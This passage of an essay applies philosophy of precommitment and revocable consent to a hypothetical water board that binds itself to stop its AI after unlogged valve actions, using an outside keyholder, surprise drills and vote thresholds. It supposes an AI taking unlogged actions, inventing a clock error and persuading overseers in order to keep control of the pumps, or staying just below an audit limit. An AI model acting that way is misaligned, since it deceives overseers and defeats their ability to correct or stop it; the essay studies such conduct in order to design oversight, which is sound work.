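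Even an AI that faithfully followed the January instruction would create a second problem. To hold the board to its earlier decision, the AI would have to disobey a present order, and an order to stop the AI is also a present order. Suppose the board had also told the AI in January to keep the water flowing at all costs. If the AI had learned to rank earlier instructions above later ones, it could cite that instruction when the board tried to stop it in June. The AI would have to decide which January instruction applied, whether its conditions had been met and whether the members were still thinking clearly. Overseers might be unable to tell a principled refusal from a self-serving one. Chang's proposal that an AI need not honour requests from someone whom the environment has captured has the same problem.

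An AI that refuses to stop is more dangerous than one that refuses to resume control, because people lose the authority that the commitment was supposed to protect. When the AI only refuses to resume control, people are still running the pumps. Under a safer rule, an earlier instruction may make the AI do less than the members now ask, but never more, and the AI always stops when told to.

Advance instructions to a chatbot could follow this rule. A woman who has had episodes of psychosis might tell a chatbot, while she is well, not to discuss a conspiracy theory that featured in her last episode and to suggest phoning her sister instead. If she later fell ill and demanded to discuss the theory, the chatbot would decline. The refusal may frustrate her and may sometimes be a mistake, but unlike the staff who followed Jessica's directive, the chatbot can't detain her, and she can still close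 the app.

The water board could also tell its AI not to argue for a restart during the 14-day wait, even if a member asks it to. This would spare the members some persuasion if the AI obeyed, and if it didn't, the board could see that in the message logs and would have another reason to distrust it. But the board shouldn't rely on this instruction, because after the audit it has reason to doubt that the AI follows instructions. A second AI could enforce the commitment without the obvious conflict of interest, but the first AI might persuade it, and the board would still need a way to stop the second one.

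### An enforcer for the water board

The best choice for the board is an outside person with a narrow task and a physical lock. The chief engineer of a neighbouring water company that doesn't use the AI could do it. She understands pumps well enough to see why the stop matters, and the board neither employs nor promotes her. The board could add a ninth paragraph to its clause:

9. The operators can disconnect the AI from the pumps at any time without a key. Reconnecting it requires a key that the chief engineer of the neighbouring water company keeps. After a stop under this clause, she releases the key only when she has the auditors' notice, dated at least 14 days earlier, the engineers' signed report confirming that a loss of power caused the gaps, and the record of the board's vote. For the chlorine exception she releases a separate key that works only the dosing equipment. She accepts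 no messages from the AI and does not consider whether a restart is wise. The board owes this undertaking to the towns it supplies as well as to her, and it cannot replace her during a stop.

This arrangement meets Elster's condition, because the board cannot reconnect the AI during the wait without breaking a lock. Members can still stop the AI whenever they like. The keyholder needs a deputy in case she is ill, and a lawyer would have to check that the towns can enforce the undertaking. Members whom the AI has convinced may telephone the keyholder and plead its case, but she can simply refer them to the list of documents.

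If the lock failed, the independent meters would show pumps moving when no operator had moved them. A failure of nerve is harder to detect before a real emergency, so the auditors should hold some practice stops without warning. Giné and colleagues note that smokers knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass by quitting for a few days. Operators could prepare for an announced practice stop in the same way. In a surprise one, one member would pretend the AI had convinced him, order the operators to wait and ask the keyholder for the key. If anyone obeyed, the enforcer would have failed the test.

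Drills can expose an unreliable enforcer much faster than they can show that an enforcer is reliable. At one surprise drill a quarter, 20 drills would take five years, and 20 without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. At a 14% failure rate, the expected loss would still be 2.7.

The commitment could also fail without anyone breaking it if the auditors never declare that the trigger has occurred. Karnofsky felt that the prospect of very burdensome requirements put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, and auditors who know that their finding will shut down a regional network may feel similar pressure. The board's clause takes effect at three unlogged actions. If audit after audit reports two, the auditors may be reluctant to count a third, or the AI may be keeping just below the limit. The board should then have a second firm recount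 the movements from the original meter records.

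## Whether the later refusal must be respected

Suppose three members whom the AI has convinced ask the keyholder for the key. She refers them to the list of documents, as the clause requires, and the AI stays off the pumps. The members may feel that she has wronged them, because they are sane adults who know what they want and only their own vote from five months earlier is stopping them. Philosophers call a refusal at the time of action present dissent, and it usually cancels earlier consent. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday, for example, can call it off on Tuesday. Holding the members to their earlier vote therefore requires a reason why their present dissent doesn't cancel it.

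### Ahab and the hot iron

Schelling describes a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Three sailors hold Ahab down while he begs the blacksmith not to do it. Until the iron touches him, Ahab knows what is happening and what an unsealed wound would do. It would be hard to claim he lacks capacity, yet few viewers would want the sailors to let go.

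Schelling at first thought this case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered whether his thanks would mean they had acted rightly. If someone saved Schelling's life by hurting a stranger, he might be grateful for that too, but his gratitude wouldn't make the act right. A man who has recovered from the iron might even take back his thanks on hearing that his other leg needs the same treatment. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against years of life, even his own, any more than he can weigh one person's pain against another's survival. He thinks a bystander in such a case simply takes sides, and he sides with the Ahab who wants to live, though he notes that he isn't the one facing the iron.

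The keyholder also takes sides without living with the result, since she doesn't have to run the pumps by hand. Schelling mentions a rule of Elster's that might make her choice less arbitrary. It favours the self that plans ahead, because the other self usually thinks only about the present episode. The rule works for a dieter who wants a midnight snack, but members persuaded by an AI may have a careful ten-year plan, which the AI may have helped them write.

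Schelling also describes a good reason to release someone from a commitment. A man arranges to pay a forfeit whenever someone catches him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill or that tobacco doesn't harm him. Holding him to the arrangement would now be pointless, but he needs a way out that he couldn't also use on an ordinary evening when he wanted a cigarette. The water board's members think that they, like this man, have learned that the reason for the stop no longer exists.

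### Why people can usually take consent back

Suppose Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the day and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at such moments and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Even so, the friend must not go ahead. The example comes from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, whose view Sun (2025) criticises in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* Dougherty asks why Alfred's later answer should override his earlier one. Respect for autonomy doesn't explain it, because both answers are Alfred's own. The reason also can't be that past decisions never bind, since Alfred couldn't simply take back a promise to help his friend move house.

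Dougherty argues that consent is revocable because a rule letting people withdraw it serves them better than a rule making it permanent. People learn new facts, and their values mature. They also give permission carelessly, like a man who tells his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes and then falls out with him. The rule is also easier to follow, because someone who is present can say whether they still agree, whereas a dispute about what they agreed to last month depends on unreliable memories. People who want to commit themselves more firmly can still make a promise or agree to a penalty for backing out.

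The rule has limits. Dougherty requires the refusal to be well-formed, meaning the person is in a suitable state of mind to refuse. Other concerns can outweigh a refusal, so someone fleeing a violent mob may run across a neighbour's lawn without permission. Some binding contracts are also exceptions. A landlord can't tell a tenant to leave overnight, because the tenant relies heavily on the agreement, the landlord loses fairly little by keeping it, and a written lease leaves little doubt about what they agreed.

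American courts usually hold people to a contract even if they have changed their minds, but *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) traces a growing exception for intimate matters. In a Massachusetts case from 2000, a couple had signed clinic forms giving their frozen embryos to the wife if they separated. After they divorced, the husband objected. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not enforce even a clear agreement that made someone a parent against their will. Matsumura criticizes such rulings for never explaining why the later wish should prevail when the earlier choice was just as personal.

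Bagchi gives a partial answer in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, arguing that people with limited knowledge should keep revising their commitments and that doing so is a valuable use of their agency. A change of mind may look sudden only because other people couldn't see the reasons building up. The keyholder is in that position when she sees three members reverse themselves in a day.

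### Consent over one's own body

A video that went viral in 2013 shows a terrified woman at the edge of a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Her boyfriend counts down from five again and again, but she can't jump. She tells him repeatedly not to push her, and he promises he won't. Then he pushes her and laughs. Viewers called him a monster. In a later interview, the woman said she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did.

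Sun still thinks he wronged her, and gives two arguments that consent over one's body must stay revocable. The first is that nobody can know enough to give permanent consent. You might know everything about a dress today, including how it fits, but still not know enough to promise to wear it unaltered in a year, because your body and your taste may change. The woman could watch dozens of videos of canyon swings without learning how frightened she would be on the edge.

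Sun's other argument is that nobody has the authority to deny their future self the power to protect their body, even if that future self is too frightened to reason. A calm earlier decision may express autonomy better than a panicked later one, because autonomy is the power to act on values one endorses on reflection. But people also experience the world through their bodies at each moment, and an assault on the body is an assault on that experience. This is also why children and people with dementia keep some say over what others do to them.

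A patient who can't have an anaesthetic might sign a request before her operation that the surgeons finish it whatever she says, and then scream at them to stop. Schelling would expect the surgeons to carry on. Dougherty thinks they are plausibly allowed to, because pain and fear have disturbed her judgment. Sun thinks continuing would violate her, because fear and pain are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent and people underestimate both when they are calm.

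Sun does allow some forced treatment. A family may commit a suicidal relative to hospital against her will, even though her pleas make them feel guilty. Sun takes their guilt seriously, because they have infringed something important even while doing the right thing. On this view, the staff who followed Jessica's psychiatric directive could have acted rightly and still owed her an acknowledgement of what they had done to her.

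Sun limits the argument to the body. Consent over property can be permanent, as when someone gives a present. The board's clause takes a water network out of the members' control for a time, but it doesn't let anyone touch them. Sun's argument therefore doesn't protect their June vote, though it would still count against forcibly removing a member from the control room.

### Lasting values and earlier selves

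In *Binding the Self*, the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall proposes that the earlier decision should prevail only if it better expresses values the person still holds. Suppose a writer asks a friend to keep her phone until six and ignore any pleas for it, then begs for it back at four. If she still wants to finish her novel, the friend may refuse. If she has decided that writing makes her miserable and has given up the novel for good, the friend should return the phone.

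The case is harder when a person expects to lose the values that led them to precommit. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask her.

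By Franklin-Hall's test, the wife should probably let her husband revoke the document, since he no longer holds the values behind it. Parfit notes that most of us would also think he could release her from her promise, because he is thinking clearly. But Parfit also holds that a person stays the same over time through connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. If they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self and a later one. The wife may then think she is still bound, because she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists and the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

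Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument is self-defeating. If the young man and the middle-aged man are different selves, the young man had no right to give away the other's land. The wife may have changed just as much in twenty years, in which case her younger self's promise doesn't bind her.

Parfit's way of thinking is little help to the water board. Between January and June, the members changed their minds only about an audit, which is hardly enough to make them new selves. If it were, almost anyone who has learned something since the winter would also have an earlier self whom nobody can now consult. Members who leave the board before June are a separate matter, because their successors never consented.

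### Thanks afterwards

Psychiatrists have sometimes defended compulsory treatment on the grounds that patients later approve of it. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) tested it by interviewing 433 patients within two days of admission to two American psychiatric hospitals, and again some weeks after discharge where possible. Of the 64 reinterviewed patients who had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had said they did need to be there (5%) changed their minds.

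But patients who came to agree that they had needed hospital didn't necessarily feel grateful. Their feelings about the admission were no more positive than before, and those who had felt coerced still felt coerced. Among patients who had denied needing hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced later said they had needed it, compared with 72% of those who didn't feel coerced.

Other studies have found varying levels of approval. A study in ten European countries, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), reports that 62.6% of 1,353 involuntary patients approved of their admission three months later. Approval was lower among those medicated by force. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010) cites a review in which the share who later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial ranged from 33% to 81%. Many young people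 treated for anorexia also express gratitude later, but *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026) notes that medicine doesn't usually accept gratitude as a justification for overriding a patient.

Later approval may still be useful evidence. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, doctors may have been right not to give their refusals too much weight. But later approval doesn't cancel a refusal. Sun imagines a surgeon who repairs a broken nose and also reshapes it, although the patient has clearly refused any cosmetic work. The surgeon correctly predicts that the patient will love the result, but still has no right to reshape the nose.

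Later approval is an even weaker test when the persuader is still there afterwards. By the time a patient looks back on a manic episode, the mania has usually passed. But if the water board's members restart their AI, it can keep assuring them that they did the right thing, and they may thank whoever gave them the key. If the keyholder keeps the AI off for a year, the members may thank her for that. Their later approval therefore can't settle which decision to make, because it depends partly on the decision itself.

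The AI could also persuade members not to give the keyholder approval that the keyholder deserves. Suppose it argued after every stop that the stop had been needless, and succeeded as often as GPT-5 did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which was 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood. If every member it failed to convince approved of the stop, members would approve of 37% of justified stops and 22% of needless ones. Someone who began with no idea whether a stop was justified, and then learned that a member approved, could raise the probability that it was justified only from 50% to 63%.

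The board could ask people who have never spoken to the AI to read the engineers' findings and judge whether the stop was right. Their approval would be better evidence, but mainly because it would be based on those findings, which are better evidence themselves.

### The Subtle Sirens

Self-binding in psychiatry usually relies on the patient having lost capacity, but a persuaded board member still has hers. She is more like Odysseus in the philosopher Andy Egan's variation on Homer. The song of Egan's Subtle Sirens changes what listeners want without driving them mad, and they pursue their new desires calmly and rationally. Odysseus no longer puts his wife and son first. He wants to stay and listen, so he quite reasonably asks his men to untie him.

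Dougherty thinks the crew should untie Odysseus, because they are now holding a rational man against his will, but says that most people disagree. Those who would keep him tied up may think that how he came by his new wish matters, as well as how clearly he reasons about it. Dougherty describes the change in Odysseus as temporary, while Sun describes it as permanent. If it wears off within a week, the crew can wait and ask the old Odysseus what he thinks. If it never does, they are acting for someone who, in Parfit's sense, no longer exists. Persuasion by an AI seems to fall in between, since much of its effect fades within months but some can remain after ten.

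Brain implants may provide a real case. *Consent in flux* (2026) considers people who agree, before receiving an implant, that doctors may later remove it, but who want to keep it after living with it. This change of mind doesn't show that they have become less autonomous. The paper argues that if they still have capacity, the earlier agreement shouldn't automatically override their later wish.

The bioethicist Dan Brock objected to precommitment more generally as a "tyranny of the present". He argued that autonomy includes the power to revise one's plans, so it is wrong to bind a later self whose decision-making is not impaired. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) reports this objection but finds no conclusive argument against precommitment.

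The comparison with the board is imperfect, because the Subtle Sirens change what Odysseus wants, whereas the AI changes what the members believe. An engineer can often check whether the AI's explanation is true, but can't check whether Odysseus was right to be moved by a song, which gives no reasons. Until someone checks the explanation, the members have a complaint that Odysseus lacks, because they may be right about how to get what everyone already wanted in January.

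### Two versions of June

Suppose the auditors report four valve movements with no matching entry in the AI's log within five minutes. The AI replies that it logged all four, and that both auditors made the same mistake because they used the meters' clock, which was running six minutes slow that night. All five members find this convincing and want to restart the AI.

In the honest version, the AI is right that it logged every valve movement and that the audit was mistaken. In the deceptive version, the AI moved the valves without logging them and invented the clock error to keep control of the pumps. The members are equally confident in both versions, so the keyholder can't tell which one she is in by talking to them.

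She can estimate the odds from the board's earlier figures. Stopping is right 90% of the time before anyone hears the AI, which then convinces the board 95% of the time when stopping is wrong and 15% when it is right. The chance that a convinced board is correct is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 41%

So if the keyholder turns away every convinced board, about four in ten of those boards will have been right. If lost capacity can't justify turning them away, there has to be another justification.

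### Manipulation

The members' June decision might not count because the AI manipulated them. In the deceptive version this argument is strong, because permission gained by lying is usually invalid. For example, a householder who lets in a burglar dressed as a gas inspector hasn't given him valid permission to enter.

Refusals are different, because a false belief doesn't take away a person's right to refuse. Dougherty describes Bethany, who has told a neighbour that he may cut across her lawn. She then wrongly concludes that he stole her garden gnome, and withdraws her permission. He has proof that someone else did it, but he still has to keep off the lawn. Presumably he would have to even if the real thief had planted her false belief by framing him.

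By voting, the board members both refuse to let the operators keep running the pumps and give the AI permission to run them instead. Bethany can leave her lawn empty, but someone has to control the water supply, so the respect she is owed when she refuses access to her own property doesn't settle who should run the pumps. In the deceptive version, the lie undermines the members' permission, so the keyholder would not wrong them by refusing to act on it.

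In the honest version, the AI tells no lie that could justify withholding the key. Manipulation and falsehood can also occur separately. An AI might exaggerate the danger of manual control to get members to accept a true account of the clock, or it might sincerely believe a false account. If the keyholder could refuse the key only after someone had proved manipulation, she would usually have to release it, because the proof would rarely arrive in time. Manipulation is a good reason to reverse a restart once investigators discover it, but can't by itself justify an automatic stop.

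### Acting for others

Another possible justification is that the members don't own the decision in the way that Alfred owns his ear, because they control the water network on behalf of the towns it supplies. This is true whether or not the AI is lying, so the keyholder can rely on this justification without first finding out.

Dougherty's reasons for letting people withdraw consent are also weaker here than they are for an ear. The clause is in writing, so there is little doubt about what the board agreed to. The towns depend on it, and members lose little personally by keeping to it. The arrangement is more like a lease than like Alfred's appointment. But one of Dougherty's reasons still applies in full, because the board in June may know more than the board in January did.

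The duty to the towns also counts against binding. Alfred may keep his ear unpierced for a silly reason, but members of a water board aren't free to ignore evidence that a stop is harming the public. If the audit was mistaken, every day of manual control harms the towns without protecting them. The members' office takes away their personal right to get their way, but it also gives them a stronger duty to correct a mistake.

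A related problem arises in medicine, where some writers want people who receive animal organs to give up the right to withdraw from infection-control rules. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) objects that this can't be a Ulysses contract, since the patients don't expect a period of irrationality. Protecting other people is more likely to justify holding them to the rules, if anything does. Those patients would also be giving up control over their own bodies, whereas the board members can go home, resign or tell the newspapers that the stop is a mistake. The clause should protect these freedoms. If it stopped members from speaking publicly, the towns affected by the stop might never hear that it was a mistake.

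### A short restraint

The members have less to complain about if the stop is brief and they can undo it. A pause gives engineers time to expose the lie in the deceptive version, and only delays the right decision in the honest one. Keeping an AI off the pumps for a day while someone checks a clock is more like taking a drunk friend's car keys until morning than giving away a nobleman's land.

But the board's clause fails this test in the honest version. It allows a restart only if engineers confirm that a loss of power caused the gaps in the log. In this version the clock was slow, and there were no gaps or loss of power. The engineers might prove this in an afternoon by comparing the meters' record of a dip in the mains supply with the electricity company's record of the same dip. The keyholder would still have to refuse the key because the engineers' report wouldn't be on her list, and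 a stop meant to last two weeks would continue indefinitely.

January's vote can't justify the keyholder in keeping the AI off after engineers have shown that it took no unlogged actions. The members agreed to stop the AI if it took such actions, whatever the reason for them, and they accepted that some stops would be needless. But they did not agree to keep it off after the engineers had ruled those actions out.

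The board should therefore add a second route to the fourth and ninth paragraphs of its clause. The keyholder would release the key the same day if engineers who have not spoken to the AI confirm, from equipment it can't reach, that the auditors' finding was wrong. The 14-day wait would still apply when the unlogged actions were real but had an innocent cause. Ending the stop early after such a confirmation does little to help a persuasive AI, because the release depends on the engineers' measurements and not on what the members believe.

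### What each position permits

None of these philosophers discusses a water board, so the table applies their views by inference. It assumes that the engineers haven't yet reported.

| Position | Honest version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | New facts are a good reason for release, if there is a way to confirm them | The keyholder may side with January's board, but can't prove that it is the authentic one |
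| Dougherty | Respect the June vote, unless the clause counts as a binding contract or the public's safety outweighs the vote | The same, unless the deception makes the vote ill-formed |
| Franklin-Hall | Release the board, because restarting better expresses the members' lasting wish for safe water | Hold the board, because stopping better expresses that wish |
| Sun | The argument from the body doesn't forbid the stop, but counts against using force on members | The same |
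| Parfit | The board can release the keyholder from her duty to it, but not from her duty to the towns | The same, unless the AI has clouded the members' judgment |

If the keyholder holds a board to its earlier commitment when the board was right to change its mind, then by Franklin-Hall's test she may have overridden people who had the authority to decide. Sun separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person who did it deserves blame. By that distinction, the keyholder could act without authority and still be blameless, because she had no way of knowing that the board was right.

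A 59% chance that the members are wrong would be a poor reason to operate on someone who was screaming at the surgeon to stop. It is a much better reason to leave a network on manual control overnight, because the members' bodies aren't at stake, they hold their power for others, and a wrong guess causes a day's delay. The case for binding the board depends on both the members' duty to the towns and the shortness of the stop. If the members were deciding only for themselves, the keyholder would be overriding their control of their own affairs on odds only slightly better than a coin toss. The stop must also end promptly so that a mistake by the keyholder doesn't harm the towns indefinitely.

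Even when the keyholder has acted properly, she and the board's auditors may owe something to members who turn out to have been right. The auditors should say publicly that their finding was wrong and that the members said so at the time. This would also protect the members from the suspicion that the AI had fooled them, which might otherwise make them less willing to speak up at the next audit.

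The engineers may not be able to tell whether the explanation is true. Suppose that, as with the repair record, they would confirm 80% of true explanations and only 0.5% of false ones. Among convinced boards whose explanation the engineers failed to confirm, about one in eight would still be right. At those odds, keeping the AI off may be best for the towns, especially if wrongly restarting it would do more harm than needlessly keeping it off. But by the third month the restraint would no longer be short, and the members could fairly complain if no one had the power to reconsider it.

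## Binding groups and successors, and leaving a way to amend

By September the stop is in its third month, and the engineers still can't tell whether the AI's explanation is true. Two of the five members left in August when their terms ended. The keyholder can remind the other three that they voted for the clause in January, but the two new members never did. The clause still keeps them from reconnecting the AI without an engineers' report that may never exist.

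Companies, governments and boards outlast the people who run them, so most commitments to stop a powerful AI would eventually bind people who didn't make them. These successors could abandon a commitment without breaking a promise of their own, like the new crew in the forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, who know nothing of the danger when Ulysses, once untied, recruits them and sails back to the Sirens.

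### Whether a people can bind itself

Political theorists know this problem from constitutions, which limit what a majority may do and are usually hard to change. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects defences of such limits as a form of self-binding. The American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and the economist Friedrich Hayek compared them to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. But most people who live under a constitution had no part in writing it. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that enforcing a constitution after its makers have died is an act of force, not of right.

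Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework from two centuries ago should have such power today. As Kis (2009) restates his defence in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If they could easily reopen that question, anyone who lost a vote could challenge the voting rule. Framers who make the procedure hard to change therefore help later generations to act. Holmes compared constitutional rules to those of grammar, which make conversation possible.

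In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2006) considers the comparison with Ulysses thoroughly discredited. In the earlier work that Kis discusses, Waldron argued that people who choose a voting procedure aren't precommitting, because they aren't trying to exclude any particular decision. Precommitment does exclude one, which he thinks makes sense only as protection against an aberration, such as the Sirens' spell. When a later majority disagrees with the framers about what is reasonable, nobody is under a spell, and there is no more reason to treat one opinion than the other as what the people really want. If the worry is a passing panic, a delay would protect against it and leave the majority in charge.

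Waldron also objects that judges, unlike Ulysses' crew, have no exact order to follow. They have to interpret abstract principles, so they make decisions of their own. Rothwell discusses Waldron's example of a drinker who gives a friend the car keys. If the drinker's baby then falls ill and nobody sober at the party has a licence, simply refusing to return the keys may do harm, but a friend who weighs up the situation is no longer just carrying out the drinker's decision.

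Elster helped make the comparison popular but later gave it up. In 1979 he had suggested that periodic elections were an electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulses. In 2000 he called this a mistake, since no electorate had ever done so. Constitution-makers may be binding other people instead of themselves, and *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2009) raises the possibility that legislatures do this to gain more freedom of action. Elster argued that an individual has a part that plans for the whole person, but no group in society has an inherent claim to speak for everyone. He also doubted that constitutions could bind at all, because a person can give control to someone else, but a society has almost nobody outside itself to give it to. Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund are an exception, but even they can only make it more costly to break a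 commitment.

Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, objects to the comparison with Ulysses for a different reason. Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew, but a scattered population can't give orders until it has rules for making decisions and knows who its members are. Small elites can act before then, and may bind themselves because they benefit from it, as when a government's reputation for repaying its debts lets it borrow cheaply.

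Some of these objections don't apply to the water board. It was already a working body in January, and it found an outside enforcer. The keyholder checks a list of documents, which makes her more like Ulysses' crew than a judge. But Elster's point about binding other people applies fully to the two new members. The members who left in August may have gained from the clause, since they took credit for being careful and left their successors to find staff to run the pumps.

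It is harder to say whether Waldron's main objection applies. If an AI has misled the board, something like an aberration has occurred. If the new members think manual control costs too much, they simply disagree with the old ones, and may have reached that view without the AI's help. A misled board and one that merely disagrees with its predecessors might both discuss the matter calmly and cast the same votes.

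### Comparing procedures instead of people

By 2009 most theorists thought Waldron had settled the matter. Kis reopened it by dropping the assumption that the people who make a commitment must be saner than those it binds. He argues that the important question is whether one way of deciding is more likely than another to reach the right answer.

His example is a party of elected politicians who know that many voters are mistaken about something. They give in to these voters because they expect the rival party to do more harm if it wins. The politicians may be sincere and rational, yet their choice may deprive someone of their rights. Judges who don't answer to voters or legislators don't have this reason to give in, so a community that cares about fairness has reason to let a court review some of its laws.

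By this reasoning, the water board can claim that people who rely on engineers' measurements make fewer mistakes than people who rely on how convincing the AI was, without claiming that January's members were wiser than September's. New members can accept this even if they want the AI back. They can also check it, because the board's auditors know the right answers in a rehearsal and can show them how often each procedure fails. In disputes about constitutional rights, nobody can check which answers are right, and Waldron finds no convincing evidence that courts do better than legislatures. If the engineers' test rejected most true explanations, the same reasoning would favour changing the test.

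Kis adds that people who hand a decision to someone else govern themselves only if they can still correct the result. Citizens can vote out their representatives. A legislature can overrule judges by amending the constitution, which should be difficult but possible, or rewrite a law that a court has struck down. A group's commitment to stop an AI also needs a way for later members to correct it.

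Rothwell questions an assumption she finds on both sides of the debate, that people must choose a commitment themselves for it to be real. She thinks people can have commitments they never chose, including constitutional ones, and that constitutional limits are undemocratic on purpose. Her view might explain how the clause can bind the new members, but it doesn't show that binding them is fair, which she treats as a separate question.

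### What successors can still decide

We can judge whether a commitment is fair to later members by what it leaves them able to do. For example, one board might require that operators always be able to disconnect the AI within an hour, while another might bar the network from ever using an AI that has taken an unlogged action.

The disconnection rule lets later members use the AI or stop using it. Without the rule, an earlier board might let the AI take over so completely that nobody remembered how to run the pumps by hand, leaving later boards no real choice. The rule requires every later board to pay for trained operators and working manual controls, but like the rules of grammar in Holmes's comparison, it makes later decisions possible.

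The permanent ban settles how much an unlogged action matters compared with losing the use of the AI. Later members may know more about both, and reasonable people can disagree about which matters more. By forbidding later members to reconsider, the people who wrote the ban would be imposing their own view.

The water board's clause does some of each. The quick stop preserves a choice. The test for restarting also protects later members at first, because it gives engineers time to investigate before anyone returns control to the AI. But if the evidence has been lost and the stop lasts for years, the test imposes the board's January view of the risk on people who may not share it.

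A unanimous vote in January can't settle whether this is fair to the new members, who had no part in it. Waldron has argued that a democratic vote for an undemocratic policy doesn't make the policy democratic. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends precommitment theories against this criticism. Whoever is right about constitutions, the board owes the new members a reason that doesn't depend on the January vote.

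### A proposal to bind governments

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the agreement, which Burnham wants to call the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
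- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Andy Burnham will host its summit in Manchester that November, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

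Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement doesn't mention AI that talks its overseers out of a decision. But the proposal raises the same question about successors. If a government permanently lost control of an AI, later elected governments would have no control either. An agreement that preserved the ability to step in would protect later voters' choices, much as the disconnection rule protects those of later boards. It could also provide some of the outside pressure that Elster thought a single society lacks, and states might find it easier to hold back if their rivals had made the same commitment.

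There is also a reason to agree soon. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

The word "always" is harder to defend, because that evidence may change. Suppose engineers later prove that an AI can run a power grid more safely if no human can override it. A future electorate might reasonably want to allow this. By Waldron's standard, that electorate would genuinely disagree with the compact's signatories, who would have decided on weaker evidence. Defenders of the compact could reply that the AI might have talked the electorate into it. That is a real danger, but dismissing the electorate's view for that reason alone would mean dismissing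 any change of mind in the AI's favour, however good the evidence.

"Control" also needs interpretation. It could mean that a person approves every important action, or only that someone can switch the system off. Whoever chose between these meanings would have the kind of power that Waldron objects to giving judges. Which humans keep control matters too, since an oppressive government could use an obedient AI against its own people.

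States haven't agreed to anything yet, and Barker thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically. Even if a state signs, a later government might withdraw, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The compact would be fairer to successors if states made the ability to step in permanent but set more specific limits on AI for a fixed term, with a review at the end.

### Three votes or four

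The water board also has to decide how many votes it should take to change its clause. Suppose new rehearsals in September show that the AI has a 40% chance of talking each of the five members into repealing the clause when they should keep it. If the members make up their minds independently, the chance that at least *k* of them give in is

Σⱼ₌ₖ⁵ C(5, *j*) × 0.4^*j* × 0.6^(5−*j*)

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of five. For three votes this is 23.0% + 7.7% + 1.0%, or about 32%. For four votes it is 7.7% + 1.0%, or about 9%.

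Requiring a fourth vote also blocks some sound arguments. If a sound case for repeal has an 80% chance of convincing each member, it gets at least three votes 94% of the time but at least four only 74% of the time. In return, a successful vote is better evidence that the argument is sound. A sound argument is about three times as likely as an unsound one to get at least three votes, and more than eight times as likely to get at least four.

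All of this assumes that the members make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on some occasions they all respond to an argument the same way, with a 40% chance that it convinces everyone and a 60% chance that it convinces nobody. The table shows the chance that the board wrongly repeals the clause.

| How often the members move together | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
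|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| A quarter of the time | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Half the time | 36% | 24% | 21% |
| Always | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Each member is equally gullible in every row, but requiring more votes protects less as the members' mistakes become more alike. If they always vote the same way, requiring more votes adds no protection, and a unanimous vote is only twice as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one.

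Kis makes a similar point about Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group will more often reach the right answer by majority vote. If each member independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, a board of 25 would be wrong only about 15% of the time, compared with 32% for a board of five. But Kis notes that voters' mistakes don't cancel out when they all lean the same way. For example, taxpayers who don't see all the government's revenue tend to underestimate what public services cost. An AI that gives every board member the same misleading account of the network would also push their mistakes in the same direction.

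Letting only some board members hear the AI would reduce this danger. If two members didn't hear it and repeal took four votes, an argument that convinced all three listeners would still leave repeal one vote short.

Requiring four votes for every amendment would also let the AI block the board from making the clause stricter by winning over only two members. If it had an independent 40% chance of persuading each member, it would succeed 66% of the time. If three votes were enough to make the clause stricter, the AI would have to win over three members, and its chance would fall to 32%.

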